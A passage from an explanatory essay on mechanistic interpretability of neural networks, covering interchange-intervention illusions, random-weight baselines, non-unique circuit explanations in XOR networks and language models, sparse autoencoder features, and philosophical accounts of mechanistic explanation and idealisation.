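Even a simple rotation can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. A network with three units can illustrate the problem. Unit r is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. Unit c has the same values, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit d is 0 for every review. The verdict is favourable when r + 3d is positive, so in normal use it depends only on r.

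Swapping c alone or d alone between reviews changes nothing. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, we can swap the activations' position along the direction that weights c and d equally. For an unfavourable review, c = −1 and d = 0. Inserting the position from a favourable review adds 1 to both, so c becomes 0 and d becomes 1. Now r + 3d is −1 + 3 = 2, and the verdict flips. The reverse swap also works, so the direction has an IIA of 100% as a carrier of the verdict, although the network never uses it that way. The swap copies information from c, which has no effect on the verdict, into d, which does affect it but normally carries no information.

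Makelov and colleagues found illusions of this kind in language models. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and others replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. In the three-unit network, at least, a researcher could see the problem by looking at the activations after the swap, because no review ever makes d equal to 1. By contrast, when we rotated the axes of the network that stored two inputs at an angle of 20 degrees, the swap produced exactly the activations of a real input.

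Another response is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about complex probes. Some proposed measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe, but the field never agreed on one solution. If an eight-layer map scores 100% and a linear map 90%, we still have no principled way to decide how much to penalize the extra layers.

Even without deciding how heavily to penalize a map's complexity, we can learn something from how complex it has to be before it fits. For the largest Pythia model, that complexity fell during training, as we would expect if the model was gradually coming to do computation that the map had done before.

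Someone might instead accept the result and point out that these maps still give control. A person who only wants to steer the model may not care where the computation happens, as long as an intervention reliably changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. However, the intervention has to work on the inputs she will meet, and a map that supplies the algorithm itself may fail on new ones. Control alone also isn't an explanation, because she could control the answer by overwriting the output and learn nothing about how the network reached it.

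### Predicting new behaviour

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that questions about which computation a system implements are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. This gives us an objection to Putnam's mapping. We can assign the rock's states to A and B only after we know which states occurred, so we can't use the mapping to predict what the rock will do next. A good account of a network should let us predict cases we didn't use to construct it.

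One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments shows how useful this requirement can be. In their main tests on language models, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that fitted the largest Pythia model when its weights were random. For the trained model, non-linear maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps fitted reasonably well. Changing the names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one without ruling out non-linear maps.

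Testing on new inputs does not always expose a map that performs the computation itself. The network that compares pairs received numbers from a continuous range, so almost every test input was new, yet the maps still reached more than 80% accuracy when the network's weights were random. The maps may have learned to compare pairs in general. A researcher therefore has to choose new inputs on which such a map is likely to fail, but may not know in advance which inputs those are.

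In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether knowing a model's internal mechanism helps to predict when its answers will be correct, including on inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism. Their tasks involved manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions.

Counterfactual simulation uses interventions to check whether the model has computed the variables that the mechanism needs. Value probing reads the values of those variables from the activations and uses them to predict whether the answer will be right. For example, if a model works out a city's language by first identifying its country, an unclear value for the country would suggest that the answer may be wrong.

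Both methods worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. This is evidence that causal analysis can find something that carries over to new situations, as we would hope if the mechanisms are real. But the methods only predicted whether an answer was correct, which is easier than predicting the answer itself. We also can't tell from this result how well a contrived map would have done, because the methods weren't compared with one.

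### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

The experiments on random networks suggest a safeguard: running the same method on a network that can't contain the proposed mechanism and comparing the scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had deliberately tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

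For neural networks, the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on many copies with random weights. The p-value measures how surprising the real network's score would be if it were just another random copy:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three do, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches.

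The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable (BERT) | Every layer does much better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
| A word's part of speech (BERT) | Large advantage over always naming the commonest | Only the middle layers do better, by a smaller margin |
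| A place's latitude and longitude (Pythia, 160 million) | Far better than guessing, even from the input embeddings | The final layers clearly do better |

The film reviews show how misleading it can be to compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. A random network can pass on which words a review contains, and a probe can learn that "superb" usually signals a positive review. The probe's success on this task is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned anything. BERT's training may still have taught it something about sentiment. Its advantage over random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger study might detect it.

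For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map reached an IIA of nearly 100% both before and after training, so the high score is not evidence of what the model learned. The linear map's IIA is better evidence because it was high only after training.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need this control too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights. The resulting dictionary entries seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models, and automatic scoring of the labels gave similar results for both. This can happen because text has structure before any model processes it. The word "never" enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time, so an SAE can easily find an entry that is active on it. A label can therefore describe an entry accurately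 even when the entry reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. An entry that is active on negation in any wording would be harder to explain this way.

Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, rotate its activations at random, or use a copy from early in training, and each choice tests something different. In the experiment on places, the random copies kept the trained model's input embeddings. A probe could explain about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from these embeddings alone, and passing them through random layers reduced this only to about 38%. If the random copies had also had random embeddings, researchers would probably have credited the trained model's later layers with geographical information that was already in its embeddings.

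## What if several incompatible explanations fit equally well?

Even when researchers allow only simple alignment maps, two incompatible explanations can both score 100%. If an explanation predicts only 83% of a network's outputs, the other 17% show that something in it is wrong, and studying them may suggest a correction. When two explanations both fit perfectly, there are no errors to study. For example, the flipping algorithm and the stored list of phrases both predict every verdict on the reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", so repeating those four tests would never help us choose between them.

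Different explanations don't always conflict, because they may describe a network at different levels of detail, as the descriptions of the sorting procedure did. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls two explanations incompatible only if they account for the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but disagree about which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs.

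### Searching small networks exhaustively

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A typical network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to try every circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways.

Researchers first looked for circuits by deleting units and connections in every possible combination and keeping each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each remaining unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. One network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or roughly 45,500 explanations.

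Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and searched the same network for units that could hold the intermediate values, requiring an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms met this threshold, with a combined total of 159 perfect alignments.

One circuit in another network of the same size had 24 readings, some of which conflict. In half of them, one first-layer unit computes "not both inputs are 1" and another computes "neither input is 1". In the other half, the two units swap roles. Both readings are possible because each unit's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are, so the reading depends on the cut-off we choose between "yes" and "no". For the first unit, a cut-off near 0 gives "not both", while a cut-off of 0.32 gives "neither".

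The rules of the search helped create this tie by allowing each unit only two values. If we let a unit register how many inputs are 1, we don't need a cut-off. The totals also include explanations that barely differ. A perfect circuit stays perfect if we add a unit that has no effect, so some of the 85 may be the same circuit with different extra units. In the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and interchange interventions eliminated all but four. Two of the four were "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These two used the same units and differed only in which activations counted as "yes".

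Networks rarely had a single explanation, even allowing for such near-duplicates. No network had exactly one valid circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

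Looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. They did not count how many competing explanations these stricter criteria would eliminate.

Ties also occur in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

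### No single dictionary of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a network's "true features". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its features can be divided into simpler ones.

They imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries describes a blue square using two entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries has one for each combination, so it uses only one, "blue square". Both can rebuild the activations perfectly. Since SAE training rewards using few entries at a time, a large SAE will tend to learn the nine combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

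To look for this in practice, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries each, and inserted entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE lacked some information. For example, the 1,536-entry SAE had an entry for "make sure", but the 768-entry SAE had nothing close to it. Other insertions made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information in the smaller SAE.

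They then trained a small SAE on the stored directions of a large one, to test whether those directions were combinations of simpler parts. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five candidates 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many of these decompositions are rough.

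Larger SAEs rebuilt the activations more accurately, so SAEs of different sizes are not strictly tied. The smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the features in the larger ones were often not atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical features exist.

### When can the evidence single out one explanation?

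*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which recommends comparing trained networks with random ones, also provides a general framework for such ties. It defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- a distribution of queries, which are questions about the network such as "what would the output be if this unit's activation were 0.9?", each with a weight
- a class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes
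- a measure of error, D, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = weighted average over queries of D(network's answer, e's answer)

Familiar scores can be written in terms of L(e). For example, IIA is 1 − L(e) when the queries are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one.

A task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the activation space. Fit is a separate matter of how low that error is, so a unique best explanation could still get 17% of the queries wrong. Collecting more data on the same queries would make the error estimates more precise, but it couldn't break an exact tie for the lowest error.

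In the paper's small example, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits: neither unit, A alone, B alone, or both. To run a circuit, we hold any unit outside it at 0. If a query changes one of those outside units, the change doesn't affect the circuit's answer.

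Suppose X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a circuit only has to match the network's output on ordinary inputs, then A alone, B alone, and the two together all fit perfectly. Looking for the smallest circuit rules out the pair but still leaves two candidates. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so no general preference for simplicity can choose between them.

We now add four queries, which set A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 and B to 1. When X is 0 and we set B to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with A alone doesn't depend on B, so it predicts 0. If all five queries have equal weight, the errors are as follows.

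| Circuit | Error on ordinary inputs | Error with the four interventions added |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 50% | 70% |
| A alone | 0% | 20% |
| B alone | 0% | 20% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% |

The task is now identifiable, and its answer is that the network has two paths. Adding queries can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of tie overdetermination. The network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, and the remedy is to ask more searching questions, usually with interventions. The other source of ties is underspecification, where the explanations have more freedom than the data can constrain. For example, thousands of complex probes might classify the same 500 reviews correctly but disagree about the next 500. The remedy for underspecification is to restrict the class of explanations,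 perhaps to linear probes.

Excluding candidate explanations can be misleading. If we had excluded "B alone" and "A and B" from the example at the start, "A alone" would have been the unique best explanation on ordinary inputs, but only because we had removed its rivals. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report such restrictions as assumptions. Asking more questions can also be difficult. In our example, we knew in advance that changing A and B separately would reveal both paths, but in a large network, backup paths may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

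### Would full access settle a translation?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She translates it as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, since one is present exactly when the other is. Asking how many gavagai there are would distinguish one rabbit from its many parts only if she had correctly translated the words for counting and sameness, and she could adjust those translations to fit either reading. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that there was no fact about which manual was right.

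Interpretability researchers have much better evidence than this linguist does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere in the network. They can therefore tell apart explanations that fit equally well only when behaviour is the sole evidence. For example, interventions can distinguish the flipping algorithm from the list of phrases.

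Quine, however, thought the indeterminacy would remain even if we knew all the physical facts, including those about the speakers' brains. Some explanations of networks do seem to fit equally well even when we have full access to the network. If a unit in an image classifier is active exactly when a rabbit is visible, the labels "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" predict the same activation for every possible image. Intervening on the unit can't distinguish the labels either, as long as we adjust our reading of the later layers to match. Similarly, the explanation in which the network triples a number and then takes two-thirds of the result still fit because the alignment map changed along with the algorithm.

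Researchers can read every number in the network, but they still need a rule for deciding which numbers count as which values. They can forbid complicated rules, but they have to defend that restriction on other grounds. A theory that bases content on a network's training or surroundings might favour "rabbit", but its evidence would come from outside the network. For many purposes the choice is harmless, because two readings that agree about every input and intervention will never lead an engineer to expect different behaviour. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know what a system believes.

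### Realists

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend their Explanatory View Hypothesis, the view that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A network's "ur-explanation" is the ideal version of this explanation, stated in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation step by step.

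Their argument adapts Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal states did not correspond to real structure in the world. They then extend the argument to a researcher's account of the network. When the account predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions for representation, they argue that it would be a miracle if the account did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They also conclude that each network has only one ur-explanation.

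Uniqueness is the weakest part of the argument. If success is evidence that an explanation is true, it supports equally successful rivals to the same degree, and incompatible rivals can't all be true. A realist could reply that XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves a network little to generalise to. She could also attribute many ties to weak tests. In the network with two paths, "A alone" was incomplete, and better questions led to the right answer.

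These replies make it reasonable to look for one explanation, but they don't guarantee that we can recognise it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point without rejecting realism. It argues that anyone looking for the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and therefore an identifiable task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation to give a person depends on the concepts she already has and what she wants to do. There could still be a single ur-explanation, which can be usefully described in different ways for different people.

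### Pragmatists

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist view that an explanation is correct only relative to a task. Some explanations are still better than others, because once a researcher has chosen the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, it is an objective question which explanation does best. If two are tied and she wants only to predict or control the network on those queries, she can use either.

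Incompatible explanations that fit the same queries equally well become a problem when someone relies on one of them beyond those queries. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success should bring progress towards a larger goal. Suppose two accounts of a chatbot predict every refusal in a test set. One says that the chatbot recognises harmful intentions, and the other that it recognises certain words. The accounts are equally useful until someone writes a harmful request without those words. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that success on a proxy justifies a stronger conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

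The pragmatist can add such requests to her queries, but she has to think of them first. The best way to do that may be to ask what the chatbot is really responding to. She could also choose a task that favours her preferred explanation. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it requires her to report the choice.

### Reporting all the explanations, or merging them

A researcher can report every explanation that ties for best rather than choose one. For ordinary inputs to the network with two paths, she would report that either path suffices. This is honest, but nobody could read 910,000 explanations, and an engineer deciding which unit to edit needs more than a list of possibilities. Sometimes the researcher can instead report what the explanations share. In the example, every perfect circuit contains at least one of A and B.

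The list would also be shorter if many of the rivals were variants of one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis, and the circuits it found were not interchangeable. So researchers have to test whether rival circuits are variants of one another.

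*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a general definition in which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, flipping verdicts and looking up phrases are different interpretations, because a network could do either without the other. But two XOR formulas that differ only in which activations count as "yes" would presumably be equivalent.

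The paper also offers a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. The researchers make two variants of each network by altering components that its circuit doesn't need, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of the other variant of the same network than to those of a variant of the second network. Each round makes this comparison once from each side. If s counts how often the variant of the same network is closer, over n rounds, the score is

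congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

The researchers first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so congruity can also reflect partial similarity.

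They then compared how GPT-2 and Pythia models identify indirect objects. Earlier studies had found that the two families used different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though some pairs from different families were unexpectedly similar. If such results hold up, a researcher might interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

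Merging rivals in this way still depends on how much detail we choose to include. Described broadly, the four sorting algorithms all sort the list and then check it, but a finer description separates them. The paper acknowledges that its definition is relative to a chosen level of abstraction and reports that definitions without such a level have pathological results.

A more serious difficulty is that, to run the test on a language model, researchers must already have a circuit from which to identify the irrelevant components. If several circuits fit equally well, each implies a different set of irrelevant components. In the network with two paths, a researcher who had settled on "A alone" would alter B, while one who had settled on "B alone" would alter A. They would produce different sets of variants and could disagree about whether another network was equivalent.

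## How much must a mechanistic explanation include, and what may it simplify?

Whether the four sorting algorithms count as one interpretation or four depends on how much detail we include. Philosophers of science were debating how much detail an explanation needs, mostly in work about brains and cells, long before anyone asked the question about neural networks. Many of them belong to a movement called the new mechanism, which holds that we explain what a system does by describing the mechanism that produces it.

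### Parts, activities and organisation

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver gave an influential account of mechanistic explanations, which describe a system's components, their activities and their organisation. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) gives the example of the kidney, which regulates the concentration of blood plasma. A physiologist explains how it does this by describing what its filters and tubes do and how they work together.

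A kidney has countless parts, so Craver also needed a way to decide which ones belong to the mechanism. Under his criterion, mutual manipulability, a part belongs if interfering with it changes the system's behaviour and setting the system to work changes the part's activity. Stopping someone's heart would end her attempt to memorise a list of words, but memorising the list has little effect on her heart. The heart therefore looks more like a background condition than a component of memory.

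The unit in the toy review network passes both tests. Setting h to zero turns the verdict on "not good" from unfavourable to favourable, and adding "not" to "good" raises h from 0.1 to 0.9. The compiled network that tracks the proportion of "x"s has a connection that resembles the heart and passes only one. Setting its activations to zero ruins the output, but its activations are the same for every input. An interchange intervention combines Craver's two experiments, because it has an effect only if the part's activity differs between the two inputs and that difference affects the output.

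### From variables to components

In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience called model-to-mechanism mapping. The variables in the model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. In causal abstraction, an alignment map links the model's variables to parts of a neural network, and matching interventions on the model and the network test whether the dependencies correspond to causal relations.

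The requirement excludes models that describe only a system's inputs and outputs. Siegel and Craver compare these to the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it makes people sleep. Saying that a network flips its verdicts because it contains a "verdict-flipping circuit" explains just as little until someone describes the circuit.

James Woodward and Michael Rescorla objected that mechanists would have to reject good explanations, such as those based on the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver reply that whether the law is an explanation depends on what we want to explain. If Anna's balloon popped because she heated it with a hair dryer, the law helps explain why, since it describes how the volume would have differed at another temperature. But if we ask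 why gases expand when heated, the law only restates more precisely that they do.

The same distinction applies to the review network. "The network rejected this review because of the word 'not'" can be a good causal explanation of one verdict, and we can test it by deleting the word. But it doesn't explain why "not" has that effect. For that we need to know something about what happens inside the network.

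### Sketches and possibilities

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) describes several kinds of model that fall short of a full explanation. Some only summarise data, some are sketches in which filler terms hide gaps, and some are "how-possibly" models, which describe a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon but may not be the real one. Craver's main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. Their equations described the pulse very accurately before anyone knew how the cell's membrane let current through.

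A "how-actually" model describes the real components, activities and organisation, and "how-plausibly" models fall between these and "how-possibly" models. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) gives the example of computer simulations of vision, which compare and join symbols and can reproduce part of what people see. A researcher can write such a program without believing that the visual system contains those symbols or operations. To find out whether it does, she needs evidence from the visual system itself, because she can't tell from the program's text.

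Completeness and truth are therefore separate matters. A programmer could write out every line of the algorithm that looks up "not good" and "never dull" in a list, and it would still be only a how-possibly account of the review network. Wang and colleagues had evidence that the 26 attention heads in the indirect-object circuit contribute to the behaviour, but they left the MLP layers running without explaining what those layers did, so their account was still a sketch at that point.

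### Which details count?

Craver denies that more detail always makes an explanation better, though critics have often read the mechanist standard as implying this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists leave out details for legitimate practical reasons. This answers only part of the criticism, because if the reasons are merely practical, the complete explanation might still be the best one in principle.

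Craver and Kaplan gave a stronger answer in 2020, arguing that only details relevant to the phenomenon count. They also recommended stating the phenomenon as a contrast, which helps with the toy network. If we ask why its verdict on "not good" is unfavourable rather than favourable, the exact weight of "not" is irrelevant. The unit gives it a weight of 0.8, but any weight above 0.4 would have made the verdict unfavourable. If we ask instead why the verdict is −0.8 rather than −0.6, the exact weight matters, because a weight of 0.7 would have produced −0.6.

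Siegel and Craver add that the model-to-mechanism requirement has always been modest. A model satisfies it by revealing some details of the mechanism, and the requirement doesn't rank models by how many they reveal. Woodward had mentioned simplified neural networks that explain how people retrieve a memory from a partial cue. Siegel and Craver accept such a network as a genuine but incomplete explanation if it captures how the real mechanism is organised, even when it leaves out the specific neurons.

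Levy and Bechtel (2013) defend abstraction more positively in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*. They argue that some successful explanations ignore what the parts are and describe only the pattern of causal connections between them. We can then use tools such as graph theory to work out how any system with those connections will behave. For example, the network with two paths still gives the right output after losing either A or B because each path is enough by itself, and the same explanation would apply to a machine with a spare pump.

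Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation would be abstract, because it has to pick out the components, causal powers and organisation that produce a suitably general phenomenon. For instance, many language models continue "ABABA" with "B", and a list of one model's weights wouldn't show what it has in common with the others. On this view, leaving out those weights improves the explanation as well as shortening it.

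The two sides are closer than the criticism suggests, since both allow an explanation to omit whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon. How much it can omit therefore depends largely on which phenomenon the researcher chooses. If she wants to explain a network's exact output on every possible input, nearly every weight is relevant and she needs something like the full trace. If she wants to explain only why negation flips verdicts, she can leave out far more, but her explanation won't cover the network's other behaviour.

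### Useful falsehoods

An explanation can simplify by leaving details out, which is abstraction, or by deliberately stating something false, which is idealisation. "The unit's activation exceeds 0.5 only when both words are present" is an abstraction, and it is true of the toy network. "The unit's activation is 0.9 when both words are present and 0 otherwise" is an idealisation. It still explains why "not" reverses the verdict on "good", but not why "not" alone gets an unfavourable verdict.

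Scientists often idealise. The usual derivation of the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, which is false of every real gas but makes little difference at ordinary pressures. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such falsehoods "felicitous" when they help us understand something real. Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that idealisations help our limited minds see particular causal patterns in a complicated world. A modeller can make one pattern easier to see by assuming that other influences are absent.

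Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, considers idealisation indispensable for modelling anything as complex as a brain. Without it, a model might be as complicated as the phenomenon it is meant to explain, a difficulty known as Bonini's paradox. His examples include representing only one of the things a mechanism does, combining several factors in one variable, and simplifying the causal structure. Interpretability researchers do the same when they study a circuit for a single task, merge many units into one variable, and drop the weakest connections.

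Will Fleisher applied this way of thinking to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics had objected to explaining a complex model with a simpler one, because the simpler model must be unfaithful to the original somewhere. Fleisher replied that idealised models in science are also unfaithful to what they represent, but still provide understanding. In his view, inaccuracies don't disqualify an explanation if they help show what matters for the question being asked.

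Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes unreliable at high pressure, and they know why, but interpretability researchers often don't know where their simplifications will fail. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside their circuit with averages, they treated those outputs as constant from one sentence to the next. This was false, but it helped them isolate the heads that choose between the two names. However, some heads that normally contribute little take over when others fail, and a researcher who treated them as constant in an undamaged model could not have predicted that. Researchers therefore need to justify a simplification again when they use it to answer a different question.

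### Are neural networks mechanisms?

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), argues that the mechanist approach suits neural networks. In this approach, researchers divide the network's behaviour into simpler operations, find the components that perform them, and then, if they can, put the pieces back together in a working model.

His best example is a study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined ten neurons in its fifth convolutional layer that respond to curves. They traced the weights backwards and found that earlier neurons detect simple edges, which later ones combine into lines and then into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the same steps. On the same artificial test images, its curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

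Rebuilding a circuit is a demanding test of a sketch, because the researchers must replace every filler term with actual weights. Their success shows that the proposed organisation can produce the detectors' behaviour. Because they also derived that organisation from the trained network's weights, their explanation is much more than a how-possibly account.

Stricter mechanists might deny that this is a complete mechanistic explanation. Craver's standard of completeness requires an explanation to include all the causally relevant parts and operations, with no gaps or placeholders. A description of a neural network usually omits the chips that run it, and the same network could run on many kinds of chip. Rabiza accepts the point and calls such accounts "mechanism sketches", a term that Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver had applied to functional explanations in psychology. He thinks sketches are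 enough for most research on explainable AI, because the hardware rarely matters. It can matter when, for example, someone tries to run a large language model on a phone.

A deeper objection is that a network is a mathematical object, and mathematical objects don't cause anything. Rabiza answers with Piccinini's example of a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. Its parts have functions, and their organised activities explain its computations, even if nobody builds one. He says the mathematical network relates to the physical one as a geometrical triangle relates to a triangular object.

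For most purposes, we don't need to settle what mathematical objects are. When a researcher sets h to 0.9, she changes a number stored in a real computer, and the verdict changes as a result. The formula for v describes this causal dependence but leaves out the voltages. Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, argues similarly that computational explanations of the brain work because they help scientists build clear models of causal structure, and that they don't need a theory of what makes something a computer. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* goes further and argues that a psychological model can be complete without being linked to neurons, provided it accurately describes the mind's own causal structure.

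If this is right, current accounts of networks have a more serious gap than the missing hardware. They are also sketches at the level of units and layers, and details about chips would not fill that gap. InceptionV1 has 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million parameters, but the study of curve detectors explained only one family of neurons in one layer. Rabiza also discusses a study in which Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find more than 4,000 features in a language model. That model had one layer with 512 neurons, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

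More effort may not fill these gaps. In some systems, each component's behaviour depends so heavily on many others that studying components separately reveals little. Rabiza thinks complex networks may be like this, and suggests that researchers would then do better to study overall patterns of connection. If Levy and Bechtel's defence of abstraction is right, such patterns are a legitimate part of mechanistic explanation, even though they don't explain what individual units do.

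### From information to organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the inferences that lead from an observation to a mechanism. The table applies four of the paper's distinctions to the full-sized review network.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Information about negation is present | A probe can recover it from the layer containing unit 57 | Do later layers use it? |
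| The network uses the information | Erasing it stops the verdicts from flipping | What does unit 57 contribute? |
| Unit 57 signals that a negation governs the evaluative word | Swapping its activation flips the verdict for "good", "dull" and other words, but leaves the network's record of those words unchanged | How does unit 57 depend on other components? |
| The components form a particular organisation | Disrupting them separately and together has the effects that this organisation predicts | Do other networks have the same organisation? |

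Moving from the second claim to the third is hard because an intervention can affect more than its target. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that receive signals from the region, so the effect was larger than the region's own contribution to song. When a component of a language model is ablated, the effect can be smaller than the component's contribution because other components compensate for the loss. In both cases, the researcher has measured a real effect but can't infer the part's role directly from it.

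To identify a part's role, a researcher should say what operation she thinks it performs, then predict what altering it would change, where, and what would stay the same. A drop in overall accuracy alone would be compatible with many other roles.

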